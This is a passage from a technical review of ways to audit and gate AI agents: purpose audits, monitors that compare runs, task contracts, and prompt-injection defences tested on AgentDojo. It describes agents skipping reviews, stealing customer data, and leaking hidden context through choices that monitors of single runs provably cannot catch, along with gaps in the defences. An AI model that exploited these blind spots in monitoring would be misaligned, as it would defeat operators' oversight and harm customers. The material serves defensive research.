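Many earlier methods assumed that an action is for a purpose only if it furthers that purpose. For the 2012 version, Tschantz and colleagues ran a survey to test this assumption against their own definition. Participants read a hospital's rule that staff may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to provide treatment. They then read four stories about a case worker who shared a record. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to cut costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeded or failed.

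The researchers received 207 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 20 participants who had made at least two mistakes on simple questions about the stories. The rest judged whether the case worker had obeyed the rule:

| Goal of the plan | Treatment succeeded | Obeyed | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treatment | no | 95% | 4% |
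| Cutting costs | yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cutting costs | no | 17% | 79% |

Survey participants judged a case worker far more by the plan than by the result. Almost everyone excused a case worker who tried to treat the patient and failed, and most people blamed one who helped the patient by accident. However, the stories stated the goal outright, which may have prompted participants to think about plans. The survey supports the definition, but it doesn't test whether an auditor can recover the goal from a log.

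For the release, the survey suggests that most people would blame an agent that skipped the review to save time, even if the code turned out flawless. They might be more forgiving if the agent had mistakenly believed that a review was on file. The auditor would still reject the agent's record unless the environment model included that belief.

### Imperfect agents and imperfect models

The audit assumes that an agent with an allowed purpose always finds the best plan, which Tschantz and colleagues concede is an unrealistic standard for people. Honest agents who plan badly therefore look like violators of an only-for rule, and an auditor enforcing a not-for rule may clear an agent that pursued the forbidden purpose badly.

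AI agents have the same problem. Suppose an agent has selected and reviewed the code, then runs one more health check before routing traffic. Unless the auditor's model gives the health check some benefit, the check only delays A by one step, and the auditor rejects the record for the same reason as the record with the export.

Ignoring small losses doesn't solve this. The health check and the export each reduce the value of the plan from 10 to 9, while the shortcut reduces it from 9 to 7.29. If the auditor ignores losses below 1.5, the health check passes and the shortcut still fails, but the export also passes, so the auditor misses the theft. The reward for A measures only progress towards reviewed code, so harm to customers doesn't affect the result unless someone adds it to the model.

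A change of approach can also cause a false alarm. The planning model assumes that an agent always takes the same action in the same state, and the 2012 algorithm rejects any log in which it doesn't. If a rollback fails without changing anything and the agent then tries the reviewed path, it has taken two different actions in the same state. Both are optimal, but the auditor reports a violation. To prevent this, the model needs to treat "one rollback has failed" as a separate state.

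The result depends on the auditor knowing what the agent could have done and how well each option would have worked. If the auditor believes that recording a review takes two steps when it takes one, the reviewed path appears to be worth 7.29 and the rollback 8.1, so the auditor rejects every agent that selects new code. A later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013), lists what a failed audit can mean. The agent may have pursued another purpose, used forbidden information, had a different model of its environment, or planned badly, and an investigator still has to find out which.

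Agents with several purposes are also harder to judge, although the case is fairly simple when the agent considers one purpose after another. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that Yahoo renames a games site for marketing reasons and then has to tell its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. They argue that it kept the promise, because the decision to send the notice served the users, and marketing had influenced only the earlier decision to rename the site. By this reasoning, an AI agent that breaks a system for its own reasons could justify almost any access it needs for the repair, so the auditor has to examine the earlier decision as well.

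Purposes are harder to assign when the agent weighs them together. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture at a conference in Washington. The traveller would rather drive but can attend both events only by flying. The conference organisers could object to paying for the flight to Washington because the traveller would have driven there if not for the meeting. The employer could object that the same flight is no use for a meeting in New York. If each flight counts as serving both purposes, the conference organisers should pay for the New York flight as well, which seems wrong. Tschantz and colleagues leave the case unresolved.

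In the release, the best plan depends on the weights given to A and B. Suppose the company wants both, and the agent adds up the rewards. If getting production to respond has more than 1.71 times the weight of running reviewed code, the best plan is to skip the review and repair the damage later. An agent with those weights would put unreviewed code live and pass the audit. If the company never wants unreviewed code to go live, it needs a separate rule against it.

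Tschantz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hospitals. Because ulterior motives are easy to deny, they see a case for forbidding physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or for requiring a second opinion. An organisation might use the purpose mainly as a guide for writing rules that are easier to enforce.

The 2012 version shows how an audit can help write such a rule. A physician with access to a regional store of medical records could read the record of someone who might become a patient or study general medical literature. Tschantz and colleagues audited simulated logs for 33 versions of this choice. When the chance of seeing a given patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record was for treatment only if it improved care about 9,700 times as much as studying did. A hospital could use this result to write a rule against reading a record unless the patient is much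 more likely than average to seek care.

Simulating logs in advance also avoids the problem of imperfect planners, because the hospital is working out what a good plan would be rather than judging what somebody did. The hospital still has to compute the plans, which can be slow. Even with only 16,250 states, a single audit took about 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time.

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) argues that existing proposals give purposes an ambiguous meaning, lack support for run-time enforcement, or both. Its alternative is based on temporal logic, which can also express task contracts that a monitor checks on a single run.

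### Purposes that limit information

An authorised purpose can limit which information influences an agent's actions, as well as the actions themselves. The 2013 paper by Tschantz and colleagues considers an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. Its database may return the gender along with other facts, so an auditor can't establish that the network broke its promise just by checking whether it received the gender.

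The network has three advertisements. The first earns 9 when the visitor is a woman and 3 when the visitor is a man, the third does the opposite, and the second earns 7 from either. A network that uses gender shows women the first and men the third. To test whether a network uses gender, Tschantz and colleagues *simulate ignorance* by computing the best plan for a network that can't distinguish database entries that differ only in gender. If women and men are equally common, the first and third advertisements each earn 6 on average, so this network shows everyone the second.

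They prove that a deterministic system that follows such a plan satisfies *noninterference*, an older security property. In the form they use, it requires that inputs that differ only in protected information lead to the same actions.

But an auditor who sees only the actions can't confirm that the network planned in this way. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally effective versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each visit passes the audit because it fits a best plan for a network that doesn't know the visitor's gender. The auditor can find the difference only by comparing a woman's visit with a man's. Choosing the version by gender doesn't increase sales, so the network isn't using gender for marketing, but anyone who knows which version goes to which gender can learn the visitor's gender from the advertisement.

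The failed release offers the same opportunity, because the reviewed path and the rollback are equally good for A. An agent could choose between them based on whether a certain company appears in the customer database. Every repair would pass the audit, but an outsider watching the releases could learn who the customers are.

### Why a single run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues base their definition of purpose on this kind of leak. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also see why the user is busy, but it must not let those reasons affect what it offers.

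Let $low(t)$ be the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs in run $t$, $hi(t)$ the sensitive context the agent can read, and $obs(t)$ what it discloses. The function $D$ keeps only the part of the context that the purpose authorises, which for the calendar is whether each slot is free. The function $\alpha$ keeps only the parts of a disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reasons given and the recipient. A set of runs respects the purpose if, for every two runs $t$ and $t'$ in it,

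$$low(t)=low(t')\ \text{ and }\ D(hi(t))=D(hi(t'))\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(obs(t))=\alpha(obs(t')).$$

In other words, if the authorised information is the same in two runs, the disclosures must be the same too. The following pair breaks the rule:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | find a meeting time | find a meeting time |
| Free slots | the same, including 10 and 11 | the same, including 10 and 11 |
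| Why another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are reasonable because both slots are free. But the offer changed with the reason for the busy slot, even though everything authorised was held fixed. A colleague who understood the pattern could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

This definition covers a different failure from the one in the release. Skipping a review needn't disclose anything, and an observer can see it in one complete record. "No routing before a review" is a *trace property*, which each run satisfies or violates by itself. The calendar rule is a *hyperproperty*, Clarkson and Schneider's term for a property of a set of runs. It is a *2-safety* property, meaning that two finite runs are enough to demonstrate any violation.

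A single run can't violate the calendar rule, because comparing a run with itself never reveals a difference. Any alarm from a monitor that checks one run at a time is therefore false. To avoid false alarms, such a monitor must accept every run, so it detects no violations. Pandey and colleagues prove this for any such monitor, however capable its model and however much of the run it can access.

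A *taint-tracking* monitor doesn't help either. It labels sensitive data and checks whether any of it reaches the output. Slot 11 comes from the list of free slots, which the assistant is allowed to share, so the monitor flags nothing.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the confidential interview. The definition would still class that run as compliant and an alarm about it as false, although any operator would want to know about it. The theorem shows what a monitor can't prove from one run, but a single run can still contain useful evidence.

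Two runs of an agent built on a language model can also differ by chance. An assistant that picks slot 10 or 11 by tossing a coin would break the rule as written without revealing anything. Pandey and colleagues therefore also consider a statistical version, in which the disclosure must be independent of the unauthorised context once the authorised information is known. An offer of slot 11 could come from the coin-tossing assistant or from one that always picks 11 when there is an interview. A monitor that sees only the request, the free slots and the offer can't tell the two assistants apart. This result doesn't apply to a monitor that can also read the agent's reasoning.

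The rule must also leave the agent some choice. If the authorised information fully determines the offer, there is no room for a leak, and monitoring single runs is enough. Someone must decide what counts as authorised information and as a relevant disclosure, which Pandey and colleagues acknowledge can take considerable human judgement in realistic workflows.

They say that reconciling this view of purpose with the planning view is still an open problem. The 2013 result on noninterference had already partly connected the two for deterministic systems by showing that an agent that plans without the forbidden information also discloses nothing that depends on it. But an auditor who sees one run can't confirm that the agent planned that way.

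### Tests with judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the actions of a scheduling agent. They wrote ten scenarios like the one in the table and repeated each three times. Each model first saw one action at a time and decided whether to block it, then saw both runs together.

| Judge | Blocked an action in the leaking pair | Blocked an action in a harmless pair | Flagged the leaking pair when shown both runs |
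|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B | 0 of 30 each | 0 of 30 each | 30 of 30 each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In 30 of 30 trials, all nine models blocked an action that openly forwarded information to an outsider, so they weren't approving everything. Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless action and never saw the second run when judging a single action.

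The results fit the theorem but can't confirm it, because it holds regardless of what any model does. The last column is more informative because it shows that most of these models can recognise the leak once they have both runs. Llama's 17 of 30, however, shows that having the right evidence doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. Pandey and colleagues give no matching figure for harmless pairs that the judges saw together, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms a comparison would cause. The repetitions mainly measured whether the answers were stable, so the evidence amounts to ten scenarios per judge.

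They also compared the published designs of six guardrails for agents, including Task Shield, CaMeL and Fides, but didn't run them. They concluded from the designs that none can reliably detect this leak without false alarms, because none compares runs. In a scheduling workflow they built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents, the guard allowed all three actions in both runs, even though the agent offered slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other.

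In their live calendar experiment, described in the first section, the agent exceeded a limit on total disclosure in 22 of 60 runs. This failure is different because a single run is enough to show it, so the theorem doesn't prevent a monitor of single runs from catching it. The guard that kept a running total did catch it, but that guard was tested on only 60 harmless runs, so its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 4.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether the guard that compared each action with the declared purpose helped, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer failures to 13 points more.

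Pandey and colleagues separately tested whether a capable agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaks the hidden reason for a busy slot through the free slots it chooses to share. They kept the free slots the same and changed only that reason. They also checked that the agent usually did share slots, because an agent that shares nothing can't leak.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Runs | Failures | Highest rate consistent with the result (95%) |
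|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reason affects the slots offered | 80 | 0 | 3.7% |
| Injected text asks it to forward information | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| User allows sharing only within a narrow window | 10 | 0 | 26% |

These results are encouraging for the leak but are weak evidence about the other two failures, since ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Even a 3.7% rate would matter for an assistant that schedules thousands of meetings. The tests also cover only one model on synthetic tasks. Pandey and colleagues point out that only the model's own behaviour prevented the leak, and that the next model may behave differently.

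Their first analysis had reported a leak, and the signal was stable across repetitions. But when they checked the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered exactly the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted an incidental difference in the phrasing of a word. The reliability of a comparison between runs therefore depends on the choice of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ includes incidental wording, the auditor will find leaks that don't exist, and if it leaves out wording that carries a message, the auditor will miss real ones.

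### What the theorem leaves possible

The simplest option for an operator who can accept false alarms is to block every disclosure once the agent has read unauthorised context. This prevents the leak, but a scheduling assistant that reads the whole calendar could never offer a time.

Pandey and colleagues also recommend comparing runs, either while the agent is in use or in a later audit. Two real requests rarely involve exactly the same free slots, so the operator will usually have to create the second run by giving a copy of the agent the same calendar with a different reason in it.

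Because agents are partly random, one pair of runs is weak evidence, and no finite number of runs can give a conclusive answer for every possible agent. An auditor can find large leaks with fairly few runs. If an assistant offers slot 11 half the time before an ordinary meeting and 90% of the time before a confidential interview, about 20 runs of each kind will usually reveal the difference. If the share rises only from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs nearly 400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

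The operator can instead prevent the leak by having a separate run write the offer from a calendar that shows only free and busy slots, so the reasons for the busy slots can't influence the offer. This requires an extra run and gives up any legitimate benefit from the hidden context. For example, the assistant could no longer leave the user time to recover after a difficult interview.

Another option is to remove the agent's freedom to choose. If the rule is "offer the earliest free slot", a monitor can check each run against the calendar, and offering slot 11 while slot 10 is free violates the rule. Tschantz and colleagues similarly suggested ensuring that the advertising network has only one optimal strategy. They also proposed requiring the agent to commit to a strategy before it can learn the protected information. In the release, the agent would have to choose between the reviewed path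 and a rollback before it could open the customer database.

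## Writing the authorised task as a checkable contract

A gate has to decide on an action before it runs. It can do this using a *task contract*, a written statement of what the task permits that is precise enough for a program to compare with the record. This is simpler than an audit of purpose, which compares the agent's actions with the best plan for an objective. The contract doesn't have to mention the agent's objective, but it can only impose limits that the gate can enforce.

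### What a gate can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider characterised the rules that a program can enforce by watching a run and stopping it. A breach of such a rule must be detectable from a finite prefix, the part of the run that has already happened. "No routing before a review" meets this condition because once the agent has routed unreviewed code, nothing it does later can undo the breach. "Production eventually works again" doesn't, because the repair could still come however long the outage has lasted. A gate can therefore stop an agent from breaking a limit but can't make it finish the job. It also can't enforce a rule whose violations are visible only across runs, such as the calendar rule in the previous section.

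The gate also needs a memory, because the same request to route traffic is acceptable after a review and a breach without one.

### The fields of the contract

Zhu and Wang write a task contract as

$$C=(\rho,\eta,s_0,L_C,B_C,Q_C,R_C,O_C).$$

The first three fields identify the task ($\rho$), the version of the contract ($\eta$) and the state in which the task starts ($s_0$). The other five contain the limits. For the failed release, we fill them in as follows.

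| Field | What it specifies | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sequences, $L_C$ | The orders in which the agent may act | select, record, route; select, rollback; rollback |
| Forbidden states, $B_C$ | Situations that must never arise | Production runs unreviewed code |
| Closing condition, $Q_C$ | What must hold before the task counts as finished | Production runs reviewed code |
| Resources, $R_C$ | What the agent may touch | This service, its code and its traffic settings |
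| Obligations, $O_C$ | Duties that are still open | Show that the code going live has a review |

The set of permitted sequences is *prefix-closed*, which means it contains every beginning of a permitted sequence, including the empty sequence. An agent may therefore stop partway without breaking the contract.

Forbidden states are needed even when the permitted sequences already exclude the shortcut, because the same sequence can have different results in different circumstances. For example, if a colleague has already pointed live traffic at whichever version is selected, select(unreviewed) immediately exposes users to new code. The permitted sequences allow that action, so only the forbidden state rules it out.

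The closing condition prevents the agent from declaring the task finished just because production responds, but it doesn't block any action. Zhu and Wang's software checks resources by comparing lists of names, so it can confine an agent to one service but can't enforce a total budget.

An agent cannot add or delete obligations. Only evidence of a kind listed in a trusted catalogue can end an obligation. If the review obligation were worded as "obtain a new review", an agent that rolled back to the old release could never close the task, because a rollback needs no new review. Under our wording, the old release's review on file is enough.

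### What the contract still permits

After the agent has performed the actions $t$, the *residual* is the set of continuations that the contract still permits:

$$t^{-1}L_C=\{u : tu\in L_C\}.$$

Here $tu$ means the sequence $t$ followed by $u$. The gate allows an action if at least one continuation in the residual begins with that action.

| Actions so far | Complete continuations left | record(review) | route(production) | rollback |
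|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | select, record, route; select, rollback; rollback | refused | refused | allowed |
| select | record, route; rollback | allowed | refused | allowed |
| select, record | route | refused | allowed | refused |
| select, record, route | none | refused | refused | refused |

After select(unreviewed), the agent may not route traffic until it has recorded a review. A per-action check can't distinguish routing before the review from routing after it, and making this distinction requires no priors and no value for $\beta$. The gate also refuses export(customers) at every point because no permitted sequence contains it, so nobody had to foresee the theft of customer data.

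However, the gate also blocks harmless actions that nobody foresaw. For example, it would block an extra health check unless the contract lists it or the gate treats it as an observation that needs no permission.

### Checking the agent's own sub-goals

On a long task, the agent divides the work into sub-goals and changes them as it learns more. Zhu and Wang represent these sub-goals as a *goal graph*, and their checker treats every change to the graph as a request for authority. Each goal has a parent, a closing condition, the sequences of actions it might lead to, and its own resources and obligations. It can also have conditions that must hold throughout. The agent may attach an explanation in words, but the checker ignores it.

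Suppose the agent wants to add or replace a goal below a parent $p$. Let $K_p$ be the continuations the parent still permits and $K_\Delta$ those that the new goal might produce, together with any remaining work. The main requirement is

$$K_\Delta\subseteq K_p\cap t^{-1}L_C.$$

The new goal may therefore narrow the agent's options but never add one. The checker also requires that:

- no step along the way reaches a forbidden state or breaks a condition that must hold throughout;
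- the new goal uses no resources beyond the parent's and keeps every open obligation;
- finishing the new goal, with any remaining work, satisfies the parent's closing condition;
- the agent's evidence refers to the current contract, policy, state and goal graph.

In Zhu and Wang's version of the release, the agent selects the code and then proposes to replace its goal with B (production responds). The new goal's only continuation is "route", whereas the parent permits "record, route" or "rollback", so the checker denies the replacement before the agent has asked to route traffic. The proposal also fails on its closing condition, because production can respond while running unreviewed code.

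The contract limits how the agent may pursue an objective, but the checker doesn't test the agent's motives, so an agent with an unauthorised motive can still pass. For example, an agent that cares only about B could propose to reach it by recording a review and then routing traffic. The checker would allow this plan because every way of finishing it leaves reviewed code in production.

*Delegation* gives a goal to another agent without giving that agent new authority. Both agents work under the same contract and record. If one agent selects the code and the other asks to route traffic, the gate checks both actions in sequence and refuses the routing. Dividing the work therefore no longer hides the shortcut, provided both agents act through the same gate.

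A *join* lets several sub-goals proceed together. The checker doesn't assume that sub-goals which are acceptable separately are also acceptable in combination, so it examines every order in which their actions could interleave. Suppose one sub-goal selects the code and another records the review and then routes traffic. There are three possible orders:

- select, record, route;
- record, select, route;
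- record, route, select.

Only "select, record, route" is in the contract, so the checker denies the join unless the agent also commits to selecting the code first.

The number of orders grows quickly. For sub-goals with $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_m$ actions, it can reach

$$\frac{(\ell_1+\cdots+\ell_m)!}{\ell_1!\cdots\ell_m!}.$$

Three sub-goals of five actions each can interleave in 756,756 ways, and Zhu and Wang's checker gives up above 4,096.

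The checker returns one of four decisions:

| Decision | Reason | Example in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The proposal meets every requirement | A sub-goal to record the review |
| Deny | The checker has found a definite violation | Replacing the goal with "production responds" |
| Indeterminate | The checker can't establish whether the proposal is safe | Nobody can read which version is selected |
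| Reauthorize | The policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared its evidence | A colleague moves live traffic while the agent waits for the review |

Only Allow lets the agent proceed. Reauthorize suspends the task until the checker re-examines the agent's plan under current conditions. None of the four decisions changes the contract. A new contract needs the principal's approval and starts a new execution. Who may give that approval is a separate question.

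Even under an approved sub-goal, the gate checks each action again when the agent requests it. If the action passes, the gate reserves it, and the tool may carry out exactly that action once. The reservation lapses if the policy or the relevant state changes before the tool acts.

### The safety theorem

Zhu and Wang prove that, under eight assumptions, an agent working through this system never leaves the permitted sequences or causes a forbidden state. No sub-goal it adopts can exceed the contract's resources or drop an open obligation.

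The proof keeps one condition true throughout the run. Let $s$ be the current state, $K$ the continuations open to the agent, and $\mathrm{Post}(s,v)$ the states that actions $v$ could lead to from $s$. For every continuation $u$ in $K$, and every beginning $v$ of $u$,

$$tv\in L_C\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Post}(s,v)\cap B_C=\varnothing.$$

The condition holds at the start by assumption. If the agent performs a permitted action, the condition still holds because it already covered the remaining continuations. When the agent changes its goals, the checker verifies the condition for the new goals. If a policy or a relevant fact changes, the system suspends the task before another action can run.

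The mathematics is fairly simple, so most of the difficulty in practice lies in the assumptions:

1. Every action that matters passes through the gate.
2. The tool does exactly what the gate approved.
3. The model covers everything the actions might do.
4. The sequences listed for each goal include everything it might lead to.
5. The checker applies its rules correctly.
6. No change of policy, state or goals can slip in between a check and the action it covers.
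7. The starting contract and first goal are consistent.
8. There is one principal and one contract.

An agent with shell access to the load balancer would break the first assumption, because it could move traffic without calling route(production). The third assumption would fail if the model treated a completed review form as proof that somebody had read the code. The theorem also can't protect against a badly chosen contract or someone else putting unreviewed code live.

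A second theorem, on success, guarantees that if the task closes under the system's rules, the closing condition holds. The agent may never close the task, though, and a gate that refused everything would also satisfy the safety theorem.

### Tests on constructed cases

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. Each pair had a benign and a drifted version with the same contract, starting state and tools. They built all the cases themselves, although half took their general shape and vocabulary from public benchmarks. The 48 pairs contain only 25 distinct structures, so some differ mainly in names and settings.

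They compared the full system with five simpler controls. All six completed every benign case, so the table covers only the 48 drifted ones.

| Control | Completed unnoticed | Caught afterwards | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Actions and resources permitted for each goal | 39 | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| Each action compared with a declared purpose | 39 | 0 | 9 | 33 |
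| Check of the final state | 11 | 33 | 4 | 33 |
| History and all planned continuations | 11 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

The plain list let through 33 forbidden states. Comparing each action with a declared purpose prevented none of them, while tracking the history and examining the planned continuations prevented them all.

This history-aware control still let 11 drifted cases through. In five, the agent widened its resources; in five, it relied on outdated evidence; and in one, it joined sub-goals without complete evidence about how they combined. None of the 11 reached a forbidden state. The control missed these cases because Zhu and Wang didn't give it the fields needed to detect them. The comparison therefore shows what those fields add, but not that the full system would outperform another monitor with the same information.

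The perfect score is similarly limited, because the expected answers follow from the same kind of model that the checker uses and the benign cases fit their contracts by design. Zhu and Wang call the collection a conformance test and don't claim that it represents what agents do in practice. They also ran 16 of the cases through the tool-calling code of two public benchmarks and got the same decisions each time, but no language model planned the actions. The results are good evidence that the software implements the rules, but they show almost nothing about how often a real agent could work within them.

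Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for small tasks. Checking a new sub-goal took a median of 84 microseconds on a desktop-class chip. It took about 24 milliseconds when the goal had 256 possible continuations, the most the software accepts.

### From a request to a contract

All of this starts from a contract that the principal has approved. A request such as "Fix the failed release" doesn't specify the permitted sequences of actions, and Zhu and Wang's system doesn't translate requests into contracts. They would let a language model draft the contract, as long as a trusted person or service approves it. Three other designs try to supply the missing specification.

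*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a design in which the person who starts a session declares in advance its objective, the resources and types of action it may involve, and anything it must not touch. The agent can't change this declaration. For each area of work, security staff separately list prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and also sending something outside. In the tests, each area needed three to nine prohibited pairs and up to eight longer sequences.

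The declaration can't give the agent resources or types of action that it didn't already have. But it can lift the prohibition on a pair of action types by explicitly authorising both, so a carelessly written declaration can loosen the rules about combinations. This exception doesn't apply to the longer prohibited sequences.

These combinations can't express the rule for the release. A ban on selecting unreviewed code and routing traffic in the same session would also block the reviewed path. Banning the two actions in that order would block it too, because the system matches them even when other actions come between them, so it would find "select, route" in "select, record, route". The company would have to rely on another part of the design, which requires a person to approve high-impact actions.

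Muruaga inserted a malicious tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test would not depend on a model's resistance to attack. The test covered 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo. The defence reduced the success rate of attacks that send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type, to zero. It reduced the rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unauthorised changes, such as added calendar events.

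The experiment doesn't show how well people declare their intent, because the software derived that intent from keywords configured for each area of work. The rules may also matter more than the mechanism that enforces them. In a matched comparison, Progent, a system for restricting tool calls, likewise stopped every attack when it used hand-written policies, and agents completed about as many tasks under either system.

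*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses rules or a model to turn each request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading or deleting, and sets bounds on resources and effects. These permissions and bounds can come only from the user's own message, so instructions hidden in an attachment can't widen them. The system hides tools the request doesn't call for, then checks the arguments of every call. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the system refuses a call that would enter 2,350.

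The gate always applies the existing permissions as well as the certificate, so even a badly wrong certificate can't give the agent a power it lacked before. But the agent is guaranteed to stay within the user's request only if the certificate is no wider than that request and the gate doesn't underestimate what a call will do. If the certificate is too wide, the agent may do anything that both the certificate and its existing permissions allow.

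In a test with 176 synthetic tasks, an agent working without certificates saw an unnecessary high-risk tool or had an inappropriate action accepted in every attack or mismatch task. Certificates written by Zhu and Wang eliminated these cases. However, the agent completed no unsafe action under either condition, because the existing controls already turned risky changes into drafts for a person to review.

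In 306 further trials, language models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. Again no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system accepted drafts that went beyond the request in 9% to 27% of the attack or mismatch tasks, depending on the set of runs. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining weakness.

**Contracts compiled by a model.** Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, have a language model write a fuller contract from the request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside content. It has four parts:

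- MAY lists the permitted actions, their targets and how often the agent may use them;
- MUST lists the required steps and which depend on which;
- BIND specifies where the agent may obtain details that the request leaves open;
- VERIFY specifies what must be true after an action for it to count as done.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a project's owner and send that person a report. The recipient is unknown at first, so BIND might accept an address only from a particular field in the company's workspace. A message such as "send it to this address instead" can't supply the address. If the agent hasn't yet found an acceptable address, the gate identifies the missing evidence instead of simply refusing.

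Before the contract is used, ordinary code checks it and rejects it if it has circular dependencies, an important argument without a permitted source, or an action whose result nobody can verify. These checks establish that the contract is coherent, but not that it matches the request. The contract is sound only if every effect it could ever admit lies in $\mathcal A(u)$, the set of effects the user authorised with request $u$, and the security guarantee assumes that the contract is sound.

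No attack succeeded in Liao and colleagues' main tests on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and measure | No defence | TraceGrant |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 9.6% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 85.3% | 80.7% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, successful attacks | 85.0% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, tasks completed without an attack | 84.0% | 80.5% |
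| Agent Security Bench, tasks completed under attack | 42.0% | 83.0% |

The contract lowered scores on ordinary tasks by a few percentage points but kept the agent working when someone tried to divert it. The agent also reads the contract, which may help it plan. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks, and the undefended agent already resisted most of those in AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figures aren't comparable with Muruaga's, since his experiment forced the agent to make the malicious call.

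All three designs mainly address external attacks, so their results provide little evidence about an agent that drifts by itself. The release shows how they differ in what they can express.

| | Declared intent | Certificate | Compiled contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The person starting the session | The request, through rules or a model | The request and tool descriptions, through a model |
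| Can it require a review between selecting and routing? | No, but it can require approval for routing | Only with a separate certificate for each step | Yes, as a dependency in MUST |
| Would "fix the failed release" produce that requirement? | Only if the person adds it | No | Not reliably |

The last row matters most. The request doesn't mention the review, so the company has to add that rule to every contract for a release.

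### Contracts that are too loose or too tight

Legitimate tasks still succeed under a contract that is too loose, so its gaps go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. When Muruaga deleted one prohibited pair from a complete list, the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents, rose from 0% to 39.9%.

Even the complete lists had gaps. In the AgentDojo experiment, 18 attacks succeeded despite the defence. Four of them deleted files because no rule prohibited combining reading with deleting. The rules for that area of work had a perfect score on Muruaga's measure of coverage, which counts how many of the listed dangers the rules prevent and so misses any danger not on the list. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, so the rules couldn't be used to separate the attacks from the task.

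Deleting rules on purpose can also show whether the tests cover them. Zhu and Wang introduced 13 defects into a model of their system, one at a time, and found a run that exposed each. A company could do the same with its contracts by removing, for example, the review requirement. If every test still passes, the tests don't cover that requirement.

A contract that is too tight is easier to notice, because it blocks ordinary work. Muruaga's defence lowered the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. In banking, the strict version lowered it by 18.8 points. Operators can find such problems by first running a contract in a mode that logs the actions it would have refused but lets them proceed. Zhu and Wang's certificate system and Muruaga's intent checks both have such a mode. Someone has to examine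 the logged refusals, because some might be correct responses to drift.

Tightening a loose specification can easily block useful work. When Zhu and Wang applied stricter bounds to the certificates from their trials, the inappropriate drafts disappeared, but so did much of the useful work. They wrote those bounds after seeing the failures, so the bounds might do worse on new tasks.

If the reviewer finds a serious fault and the agent records that review, the release contract allows only "route" as the next step. The contract is too loose because it lets the agent put the rejected code live, and too tight because it forbids a rollback. Testing it against four legitimate and three illegitimate runs reveals the problem. The legitimate runs are the reviewed path and rollbacks at the start, after the selection and after a rejection. The illegitimate runs route traffic with no review, with a review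 recorded too late, or after a rejection.

| Permitted sequences | Legitimate runs accepted | Illegitimate runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed path only | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| The contract above | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| The same, plus a rollback after the review | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Any order of the four actions | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Approval and rejection as separate actions | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

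The forbidden state would still stop the two runs that send unreviewed code live, even if the contract allowed actions in any order. It wouldn't stop the rejected code, because that code has been reviewed. Adding or removing sequences can't solve this, because record(review) is recorded the same way whether the reviewer approved or rejected the code. The company has to split record(review) into two actions, one for an approval and one for a rejection, and permit routing only after an approval.

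## Deciding to allow, ask or refuse under uncertainty

A contract settles only the cases that somebody foresaw. In other cases, and whenever the checker can't establish a fact it needs, the gate has to decide whether to allow the next action, refuse it or ask a person. It bases that decision on an estimate of the probability that the agent is pursuing an unauthorised objective.

### Weighing the possible losses

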